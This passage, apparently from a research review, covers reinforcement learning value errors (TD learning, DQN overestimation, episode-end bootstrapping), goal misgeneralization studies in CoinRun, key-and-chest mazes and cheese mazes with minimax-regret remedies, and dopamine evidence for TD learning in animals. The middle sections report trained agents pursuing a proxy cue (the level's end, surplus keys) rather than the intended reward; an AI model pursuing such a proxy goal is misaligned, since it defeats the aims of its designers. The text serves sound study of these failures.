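A result by Yann Ollivier helps to explain why. For policies that make each step as often as its reverse, as in these random walks, TD learning minimises

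γ × (error in the differences between successive states) + (1 − γ) × (squared value error)

With γ = 0.99, the first term has 99 times the weight of the second. The first term is zero when neighbouring states all have the same error, so TD learning produces a broad error rather than a sharp change beside the wall.

Better inputs reduced TD's value error. The error fell sharply when Penedones and colleagues redrew the coordinates by hand so that points on opposite sides of a wall lay far apart. They also took inputs from networks trained either to recognise which positions were close together in time or to predict the agent's average discounted future position. Both methods gave smaller but significant improvements without using knowledge of the walls. The second needed Monte Carlo targets, since TD targets would have caused the same leakage again. The tests used only simple mazes, and they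 did not claim that the learned inputs would work for complex images.

### Overestimation after Double DQN

Double DQN's two sets of estimates are not fully independent, because one is an older copy of the other. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) measured the remaining overestimation by comparing action values with the returns that followed in completed test episodes. They trained each agent five times on each of 57 Atari games. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*.

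Their alternative trains two sets of action values and uses each to evaluate the action chosen by the other. The two sets share most of a network but have separate output layers and learn from different samples of stored experience. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved scores in 47. The aggregate score was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

Reducing overestimation did not always improve play. Using two entirely separate networks reduced the estimates further, often below the actual returns, but the aggregate gain over Double DQN was only 23%. Giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and made this agent play much worse in a test on 11 games. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that changes that make the two estimates more independent also affect how well the networks learn.

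Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, proposed another source of overestimation. DQN processes the screen with layers shared by all actions, then outputs a separate value for each action. If an agent moves left and earns a point, training raises the value of moving left on that screen. The next screen usually looks almost the same, so the value of moving left rises there too, while the values of other actions do not. Moving left may then become the highest-valued action on the next screen, and its inflated value enters the target for the rewarded step.

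If the two values always rise together, repeated training on this one step follows

Q ← r + γQ

Starting from 0, with r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate rises to 1, 1.99, 2.97 and so on, towards a limit of r/(1 − γ) = 100, even though the agent may have earned only one point. Chen and colleagues call this a self-reinforcing trap. It can happen without random errors, so a second network that generalises in the same way could make the same mistake.

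Their direct evidence comes from the game *Alien*. They counted how often, in batches of 32 stored steps, the action just taken was also the highest-valued action on the next screen. With 18 possible actions, random choice would produce fewer than two matches per batch on average, but the counts were consistently high. However, a player moving down a corridor should often repeat the same action, so these matches do not prove that the values were wrong.

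A stronger test forbade the target from using the same action again after a positive reward. This clearly improved scores in *Alien*. It made less difference in *Amidar*, *Bank Heist* and *Breakout*, where the unrestricted agent sometimes did slightly better. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between games to the frequent rewards in *Alien*, and suggest that some self-reinforcement may help when rewards are rare. The rule can also make a target too low if repeating the action is best. The comparison tracked average action values and scores, so it does not show how much closer the estimates came to the discounted returns.

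Their complete agent also used 16 networks, reset any layer in which a few weights had grown unusually large, and capped targets using discounted returns from the agent's own play. After 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, its median score was 1.045 times the human level, compared with 0.917 for BBF, the next best agent by this measure. BBF had a higher mean, 2.247 compared with 1.799. Because the agent combines several changes, these scores are weak evidence about the trap itself.

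### Bootstrapping past the end of an episode

A programming mistake can inflate values even if the learning method is sound. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges or diverges, and the treatment of an episode's last step is one such choice. The correct target is

R + γ(1 − d)V(S′)

where d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. No reward can follow the end, so the target for the last step must be the final reward alone. If a program leaves out d, it adds the estimated value of whatever state it has stored next.

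Many environments restart automatically, so this state may be the first of a new episode. In the chain of three cues, C's target would then be 1 + γV(A) instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, the estimates would settle at about 33.0 for A, 33.3 for B and 33.7 for C. Each episode's total reward is only 1, but the estimates would include the discounted rewards of all later episodes. Without discounting, the estimates would rise forever.

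If the program stores the final screen instead, no training step begins there, so none corrects its value. The network's generalisation from other screens determines that value. If the network always gives the final screen the same estimate as C, that estimate approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A check of the Bellman error can miss this fault. If the check uses the same faulty target, the error will be zero once the estimates have converged. Comparing the estimates with the actual return, which is 1, exposes the fault.

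If a time limit cuts off a task that would otherwise have continued, the program should bootstrap, unlike at a real end. In the earlier example of an agent that would earn 1 per step forever, the state before the cut-off is still worth 100, but treating the cut-off as a real end would give that state a target of 1.

Researchers must also decide what counts as an episode. Chen and colleagues end a training episode when the player loses a life, whereas Nagarajan and colleagues end an episode only when the game is over. If a player has three lives and earns 10 points in each, the correct undiscounted value at the start is 10 under the first rule and 30 under the second. A critic that had perfectly learned the first value would still show an error of −20 if its estimate were compared with the return from the whole game.

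### When the ranking survives

An agent that always takes the action with the highest value can act well with inaccurate values if they rank the actions correctly. In 2015 experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN played *Pong* optimally even though it slightly overestimated its returns. In the 2018 study, van Hasselt and colleagues found that agents in some Q-learning runs still played reasonably well with values around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum. They inferred that the ranking of actions was still roughly correct. Across all the configurations, however, impossible values tended to go with lower scores.

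Adding the same number to every action's value leaves the order unchanged, as does multiplying them all by the same positive number. More generally, the best action stays ahead of another action as long as

error of the other action − error of the best action < true difference between their values

This true difference can be tiny. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.818 if it arrives after 20 further steps and 0.810 after 21. An agent can overestimate both routes by 500 and still choose the shorter one. But if it overestimates the longer route by 0.01 more than the shorter one, it will choose wrongly. If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent will choose wrongly almost half the time.

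One such mistake delays the agent by only a step, but an agent that repeats it may never reach the reward. Chen and colleagues point out that wrong choices also affect learning, because the agent gathers experience from worse play. Bootstrapping can spread the wrong ranking to earlier states, and in 2015 van Hasselt and colleagues used this to explain the damage from uneven overestimates.

Even a uniform error can change how actions rank when one of them ends the episode. Suppose an agent can finish now for a reward of 1, or wait without reward and move to a state with a true value of 0.9. Finishing is better, but if the critic overestimates every state by 5, the target for waiting is 0.99 × 5.9, or about 5.8, with a discount factor of 0.99. The target for finishing remains 1 because it doesn't include an estimate of a next state. The agent will keep waiting for as long as the error lasts.

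## Experiments that separate the cue from the reward

To learn whether an agent values a reward or a cue that always accompanies it, such as the cans or the kitchen in the robot example, researchers train the agent where the two always occur together, then test it where they do not. Researchers cannot tell from tests in familiar levels, because the cue and the reward still occur together there.

### A coin at the end of every level

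The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A program generates each level at random. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from a single coin at the far right, beyond obstacles and enemies that kill the character on contact.

When the coin is always at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They did not learn during the test, so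 they could not correct the mistake.

Goal misgeneralization is when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. Langosco and colleagues define this formally by comparing two explanations of an agent's movements. The agent is either pursuing some reward or following a fixed rule that links what it sees to what it does. It misgeneralizes if the first explanation fits better and its reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally defined "low".

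Agents often run into the coin by accident, so the number of coins they collect means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with one that could not see the coin. When the coin was moved, agents trained with it always at the end of the level missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so the coin may have had some effect on them.

Other teams found that the coin had little or no effect on the agent's behavior. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected 59.13% of the coins, while a program that only cycled through three ways of moving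 right collected 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind the agent.

### What the critic responded to

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic as well as the actor, whose results are described above. They averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

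A high estimate at the end of a level is correct in training, where the reward is a few steps away. It is wrong when the coin is somewhere else, because an agent that stays at the end gets nothing. The lack of response to a coin in the middle of a level is harder to judge, because a coin the agent runs past adds nothing to its return. Langosco and colleagues did not report returns from the scenes in these images, so the images show that the estimates followed the end of the level but not how large the errors were.

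Attribution maps, which show how much each pixel affected the estimate, gave weaker evidence. Langosco and colleagues found that the wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin. They ignored whether each effect was positive or negative because the signs were often hard to understand. For example, buzzsaws, which kill the character, sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the wall appeared more important than the coin, but that the maps alone could not rule out some effect of the coin.

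*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of another CoinRun agent, had suggested a reason for the confusing signs. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view, the network can add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions fit the training levels, just as different weights for the light and the tone fitted the same data in the earlier example.

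The only reward in *Understanding RL Vision* was a fixed bonus for the coin, so the critic's estimate was easy to interpret as the probability of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay. Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer and grouped the results into features that responded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. They then looked for steps with unusually high or low advantage estimates, which can occur when the critic's estimate changes suddenly.

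Two false detections each changed the network's estimate for a single step. The estimate rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, and fell from 94% to 85% mainly because it mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

The false coin suggests that a coin-like shape could raise this critic's estimate, whereas Langosco and colleagues found no discernible effect of real coins. The shape was next to a wall, where coins always appeared in training, so the critic may have responded to the combination of shape and wall. The two teams also used different networks and slightly different versions of the game.

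Hilton and colleagues tested the features they had found by editing the network. When they removed the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed because of buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised that share to 32.20%, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect them. A feature found by attribution can therefore matter without being the only one that detects an object.

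### An actor that ran past what its critic valued

The behaviour in CoinRun fits at least two rules: move right, or go to the wall at the end. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. An agent drawn to the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right through it every time.

In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, and was lower once the character had passed through. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the near side of the wall highly. Neither rule involves the coin, and they conflict when the character can pass through the wall.

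This disagreement is possible because the critic only helps to train the actor and does not choose actions. Training includes no general rule that the actor should seek whatever the critic rates highly. After training, the agent can play without the critic's estimates, so nothing makes the actor's choices match them in a new situation.

The actor can therefore learn the wrong behaviour even if the critic's values are correct. Suppose the agents had been trained with a critic that gave correct values even when the coin was moved. In the training levels, where the coin was always at the end, its estimates would have matched those of an accurate critic that responded only to the wall. The actor would have received the same advantages from either critic, so it could still have learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues recognised this possibility but did not test it with a correct critic.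 Because the actor and critic shared most of a network in their agents, a critic that recognised coins everywhere might have given the actor more useful features.

An actor can also choose the right actions when the critic is faulty, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. Q-learning agents avoid this mismatch because they have no separate actor.

Differences in training may help explain the split. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun. In one method, the actor and critic shared no weights, and the critic learned only from TD errors. At least early in training, that critic had a markedly higher update rank than the other networks in every game tested. A high update rank means updates change a network's outputs in many independent ways across observations, so less of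 what it learns from one screen carries over to others. The paper did not test agents with the rewards moved, so its results cannot explain why one network learned to go right and the other to value the wall.

More recent work on critics also leaves this question open. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) tests agents on all 16 Procgen games, but its main evaluation scores come from the 200 levels used for training. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also tests agents on new levels from the same generator. In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of both the training levels and the new ones, so an agent can ignore it and still get a perfect score.

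### Surplus keys

In CoinRun, the wall has no causal connection to the reward, but in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents needed keys to get the reward. They searched a maze for keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while collecting a key earned nothing.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, every key leads to a reward, so an accurate value function should rise whenever the agent picks one up. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With ten keys and five chests, the last five keys are worthless, and collecting them only delays the reward.

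The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes an agent tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying, and spent the rest of the episode there. Langosco and colleagues described the learned behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggested that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards.

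The agent seems to have kept assigning a high value to keys after they stopped being useful, but the experiment did not measure its value estimates. The team tested the critic only in CoinRun, where it disagreed with the actor. Here too, the actor may have learned to approach keys while the critic correctly gave the surplus ones no value. A tester could check by comparing the critic's estimates just before and after the agent picks up a surplus key, and running continuations from both states. If the estimate rose while the average return did not, the critic would have overvalued the key.

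The reward in this experiment was correct throughout, so any value assigned to surplus keys would have come from learning, not from the conflation of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues described.

### Which cue an agent learns

When several cues predict the reward equally well, small details can determine which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases in which the red line blocked the way to it. This looked like a preference for colour over shape.

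*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) offers a more specific explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

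The agents received each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent could learn to find the yellow line using either channel. Given a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relied on green would choose the line, while one that relied on red would choose the gem. In a test on black backgrounds, each agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over a red line. An apparent preference for a shape or colour may thus come from an arbitrary choice of channel. In another group of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, an exception that tests of a few agents could easily miss.

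Earlier training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes. Some agents learned a single goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then recorded which object each agent reached first in mazes with two objects. They scored the objects separately for each agent and used the scores to predict its choices between pairs left out of the calculation. The predictions were right for about 90% of those pairs, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent even though training had never required them to choose between objects.

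Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Features of the first goal often still attracted the agent after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. Each maze in these runs contained only one object, so an agent learning its second goal could never approach the old one and find that it brought no reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Brown and Young measured choices, so these preferences may not match the value estimates of the agents' critics.

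### Levels that tell the two goals apart

Varied training can prevent these mistakes if the right things vary. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 CoinRun levels, the agents completed 62% to 64% of new levels. One such agent's value estimates rose so smoothly that the critic seemed to have memorised how many steps remained. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels. The additional levels taught the agents to handle new layouts, but the coin was always at the end, so no number of such levels could teach them to look for it elsewhere.

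Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed far fewer coins when just 2% of training levels had the coin in a random place, and fewer still when more levels did. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere. A similar change worked less well in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese that had always been in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, but agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

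Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many training levels must separate the cue from the reward. They built three tasks and varied the share of telling levels, meaning levels in which an agent that pursues the cue can lose reward. Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, and needed these shares to avoid the mistake:

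| Task | Usual training level | Telling level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The share of counterexamples needed to keep a model from learning a misleading cue varies by task, and it can be higher still. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language models learned to use a search tool in response to an irrelevant cue when at least 80% of the training examples with that cue called for a search. The effect largely disappeared at 70% or below, so in that experiment about 30% of the examples with the cue had to be counterexamples.

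A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why training levels that separate the cue from the reward may have little effect when they are rare. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so training that can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce this agent. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after training, the agent's average falls to 0.1. More generally, when returns lie between 0 and 1, the theorem shows that this failure is possible whenever the share of levels that separate the cue from the reward is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. It does not establish how often the failure will happen.

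The proposed remedy is to train for the worst case. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible average return there minus the agent's own average return:

regret(π, level) = max over π′ of V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

Minimax-regret training selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest and trains the agent to reduce that regret. An agent that always goes to the corner has a regret of 1 on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels appear often in training even if they were rare in the original mixture.

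A second theorem guarantees that this prevents large losses. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. An agent trained to within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training. With ε = 0.01, its average return there is at most 0.01 below the best possible, whereas the corner-seeking agent loses 0.9. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's critic is accurate.

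The theorem assumes that training can include any level the agent will later encounter, and that the reward is correct in those levels. In practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. These methods can find rare levels that separate the cue from the reward, but a method that only replays levels from the original mixture can't find any that the mixture doesn't contain. A method that edits levels could create such levels. An incorrect reward in a rare level could cause more harm than in ordinary training, because the method might select that level repeatedly.

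In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods avoided pursuing the cue instead of the reward when 1% of the levels separated the two. Ordinary training needed about 10%. The strongest method, which edited levels and used the exact best return, was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But the exact best return is rarely available outside such small tasks.

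The more practical version estimated the best return from the highest score the agent had achieved in a level. In the keys-and-chests task, combining this estimate with level editing did worse than ordinary training. High scores were hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated regret there and trained the agent on the wrong levels.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct a CoinRun agent without giving it rewards in the new levels. Their method formed two candidate rewards from images of 50 levels with moved coins, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person chose the coin reward, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. It then collected 71.70% of moved coins, up from 59.13%. An agent trained on the average of the two candidates, which required no human choice, collected 65.42%. The method is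 proprietary, so it is hard for others to check how it formed the candidates.

### Whether bootstrapping is responsible

None of this shows that bootstrapping caused the critic to value the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with λ = 0.95, so if a level ends n steps later, the full observed return has weight 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ in the training target. That weight is less than 1% with 100 steps left, about 38% with 20 and about 81% with 5.

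The critic therefore learned its estimates near the wall mostly from real outcomes. Training it entirely on full returns would have left the same ambiguity, because every successfully completed training level had both a wall and a coin at the end. In the earlier light-and-tone example, Monte Carlo learning would also give each cue a weight of 0.5, so its estimate for the tone alone would be no better than TD(0)'s.

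Bootstrapping could still make the problem better or worse, because it spreads errors to earlier states and may affect which features a network learns. One direct test would be to train otherwise identical CoinRun agents with λ = 0, 0.95 and 1, always with the coin at the end of the level, then move the coin and compare their critics' estimates with Monte Carlo values. If the critic trained with λ = 1 valued the empty end of the level as highly as the others did, bootstrapping could not be the main cause.

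## Evidence from animals that respond to cues for reward

The CoinRun agents were no longer learning when the coin moved, so they could not learn that the end of the level was worthless. Some animals keep responding to a cue even though they have ample opportunity to learn not to. In a 1969 experiment by Williams and Williams, pigeons kept pecking a lit key even though each peck cancelled the food that would have followed.

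Such behaviour is relevant to artificial agents because TD learning is a leading model of how the brain learns about reward. If the model is right, an animal and a computer program may respond to a worthless cue for the same reason. But animals also have inborn responses and changing bodily needs, so similar behaviour can have different causes.

### Dopamine and the TD error

The evidence for TD learning in the brain comes mainly from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the activity of these neurons in monkeys with the TD error. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received juice. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.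 If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, they fired less than usual exactly when the juice would have come.

The TD error follows the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and training has raised the estimate after the light from 0 to 1:

| Event | Reward + next estimate − present estimate | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
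| Light after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice after the light | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
| No juice after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Dip |

To place the dip at the right moment, the model has to track the time since the light came on. Schultz and colleagues gave every time step after the light its own weight, but acknowledged that researchers knew almost nothing about how the brain tracks this time.

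The TD error also accounts for an older finding called blocking. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound, a rat learns nothing about the sound, because the food no longer produces an error. The order of training can therefore determine which cue acquires value. In the earlier example, the light and the tone each ended with a weight of 0.5 because they appeared together from the start. If the agent had first learned about the light alone, the light's weight would have reached 1 and the tone's would have stayed at 0.

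Later recordings tested more precisely whether dopamine activity matches the TD error. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that dopamine neurons in monkeys followed the error closely in a task with several steps, where the error depends on the sum of several future rewards.

### A gradual shift from reward to cue

If every moment after a cue has its own estimate, TD(0) should move the error back from the reward one step at a time. In the chain of cues A, B and C, the largest error came at the reward in the first episode and one step earlier by the third. For years, researchers saw the response to the cue grow and the response to the reward shrink, but they saw no response moving back through the time between them. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* also found that, in mice, the reward response fell within a single session, while the cue response took weeks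 of training to develop. Simple TD models do not easily explain this difference in speed.

Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, looked for the shift in mice that were learning for the first time that an odour preceded water. They used a longer delay between odour and water than in their previous study, which made a shift easier to detect. Dopamine activity during the delay peaked shortly before the water early in training and just after the odour later on. The peak moved earlier in every mouse, by about 4 milliseconds per trial on average. The shift was faster in experienced mice when a previously unrewarded odour began to precede water.

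The sensor responded slowly, which made small signals easier to see. The same smoothing did not create a shift in simulations that used Monte Carlo updates, so the slow sensor alone is unlikely to have produced the result. The published version of the study, *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses* (Amo, Matias and colleagues, 2022), reports the shift in both dopamine cell activity and dopamine release. A gradual shift is good evidence for TD learning, but the absence of a shift would be weaker evidence against TD learning, because some versions do not predict one.

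### A rival account

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that animals learn by looking back from a reward to its likely causes. Their model, ANCCR, measures whether a cue precedes rewards more often than chance would predict. Suppose a tone has just sounded before 90% of rewards, but before only 10% of randomly chosen moments. The difference of 80 percentage points suggests that the tone causes the reward. The animal can then turn this backward association into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

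P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a reward follows 5% of all moments, the chance of a reward after the tone is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.45. In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and the dopamine signal resembles a TD error only in some experiments.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain where the evidence for TD errors had been strongest. They concluded that the results contradicted the usual TD model and fitted ANCCR. These are five of them:

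| Test | Usual TD prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water arrives at random times | Response to it falls slightly | Response rises | It rose in every mouse |
| Delay from cue to reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Cue response falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Rewards stop | Cue response falls to zero as the mouse stops licking in anticipation | Response stays positive | It stayed positive well after the licking stopped |
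| Two cues in a row precede the reward | Response to the later cue rises first | Both rise together | Both rose together |
| Researchers suppress dopamine from the later cue until the reward | No learning about the earlier cue | Slower learning | Every mouse learned |

The result after rewards stopped matters most for cues that keep appearing without their rewards. In TD learning, every unrewarded cue lowers some estimate, so the cue's value eventually falls with enough experience. In ANCCR, the backward association changes only when a reward arrives. If no more rewards come, the cue can keep its importance indefinitely, and the mouse stops licking because rewards have become rare overall. In a related test, the reward still followed every cue, but the mice also received extra rewards at unpredictable times. The dopamine response to the cue faded faster than it had when the rewards stopped.

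Qian and colleagues (2025) challenged this account in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* with another test of extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without a cue, mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different cue preceded the extra rewards, neither measure changed. ANCCR predicts a drop in both cases, because the original cue precedes a smaller share of the rewards in each. A TD model can fit the results if it treats the time between trials as a state with its own value. Uncued rewards raise the value of that state, so the original cue produces a smaller increase in value.

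Supporters of ANCCR replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that this conclusion was premature, because mice may treat two cues as similar if both precede the same reward. A reward that follows either cue would then help preserve the association with both.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that the amount animals learned from each reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards. Ten rewards spread over an hour would therefore teach an animal about as much as 100 rewards in the same hour. Standard TD learning does not predict this, although researchers could add a learning rate that depends on the interval.

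In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) replaced natural rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. They argued that the connections between dopamine neurons and their targets carry out TD learning.

The dispute remains open, partly because a TD model's predictions depend on how it divides time into states. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that a different division might fit their data, but objected that the theory can't be refuted if its defenders are free to choose any division. The brain may also use more than one method. In *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023), rats searched a changing maze for rewards while researchers measured dopamine. New values spread step by step along the paths the rats had taken, as in TD learning. Values also changed elsewhere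 in the maze, apparently because the rats inferred them from an internal model.

### Pigeons that peck and lose their food

Pigeons peck at a light that precedes food. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes how Brown and Jenkins lit a key before delivering grain, whether or not the bird pecked. Within 160 trials, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40.

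Williams and Williams changed the rule so that a peck cancelled the grain. Each session offered 50 rewards, but *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* notes that only one pigeon collected more than 90% of them. In the paper's simulations of the experiment, the most persistent birds lost almost half the rewards in every session and did not improve. Researchers have found similar behaviour in rats, rabbits, Japanese quail and dogs.

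A simple calculation shows how the pecking can sustain itself. Suppose the lit key's value, V, is the share of trials that end in food, and the pigeon pecks with a probability equal to V. Food arrives only when the pigeon does not peck, so

V = 1 − V, which gives V = 0.5

If the pigeon pecks less, food follows the light more often, the light's value rises and the pecking returns.

The value estimate in this example is correct, since food follows the light half the time. The loss occurs because the light's value directly drives pecking. An actor-critic agent without that link would learn to stop pecking. With an estimate of 0.5, its TD error is −0.5 after it pecks and +0.5 after it doesn't, so each trial makes pecking less likely. Learning from the consequences of actions therefore can't by itself explain why the pigeons keep pecking.

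Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that pigeons made short pecks equally often whether or not those pecks were rewarded, but that long pecks depended on their consequences. They proposed that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding and that food increases them directly.

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave pigeons a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and a white key, where pecking made no difference. They matched how often food followed the two keys. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference in the rules to some extent, but kept pecking the red key.

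### Rats that approach the lever or the food tray

A cue can predict food equally well for two animals but attract only one of them. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, used two lines of rats bred for high or low activity in new surroundings. A lever appeared for eight seconds before food arrived in a tray, and the rats did not have to do anything to get the food. Rats from the active line, known as sign-trackers, learned to approach the lever, while rats from the other line, known as goal-trackers, learned to approach the tray. Both groups of ten learned at about the same rate.

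In a later test without food, the rats could make the lever appear by poking their noses into a hole. Both lines worked for the lever in this way more than control rats that had received the lever and the food at unrelated times, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers.

Flagel and colleagues then measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core of five rats from each line over six sessions. In the sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as TD learning predicts. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food did not shrink, although they had learned to predict the food just as well. The same difference appeared between six ordinary rats that approached the lever and five that approached the tray, so selective breeding did not create it.

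An experiment tested whether dopamine was necessary for learning. For seven sessions, rats received flupenthixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and both lines showed less of their usual behaviour. In an eighth session without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never received the drug, so they must have learned about the food while the drug was active. The sign-trackers still did not approach the lever.

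These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine is the teaching signal for all reward learning. Flagel and colleagues concluded that dopamine is needed for learning to treat a cue as desirable, but not for learning that the cue predicts food. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* cites later experiments in which suppressing dopamine neurons during the cue also prevented sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. However, the recordings came from a single brain region, so goal-trackers may have prediction errors in other regions.

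### Rewards that lose their worth

The pigeons and rats in these experiments still wanted the food. In an outcome devaluation test, an experimenter trains an animal with a cue and a food, then makes the food unattractive by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness, without showing the cue. The experimenter then presents the cue without food, so the animal cannot learn from a new reward.

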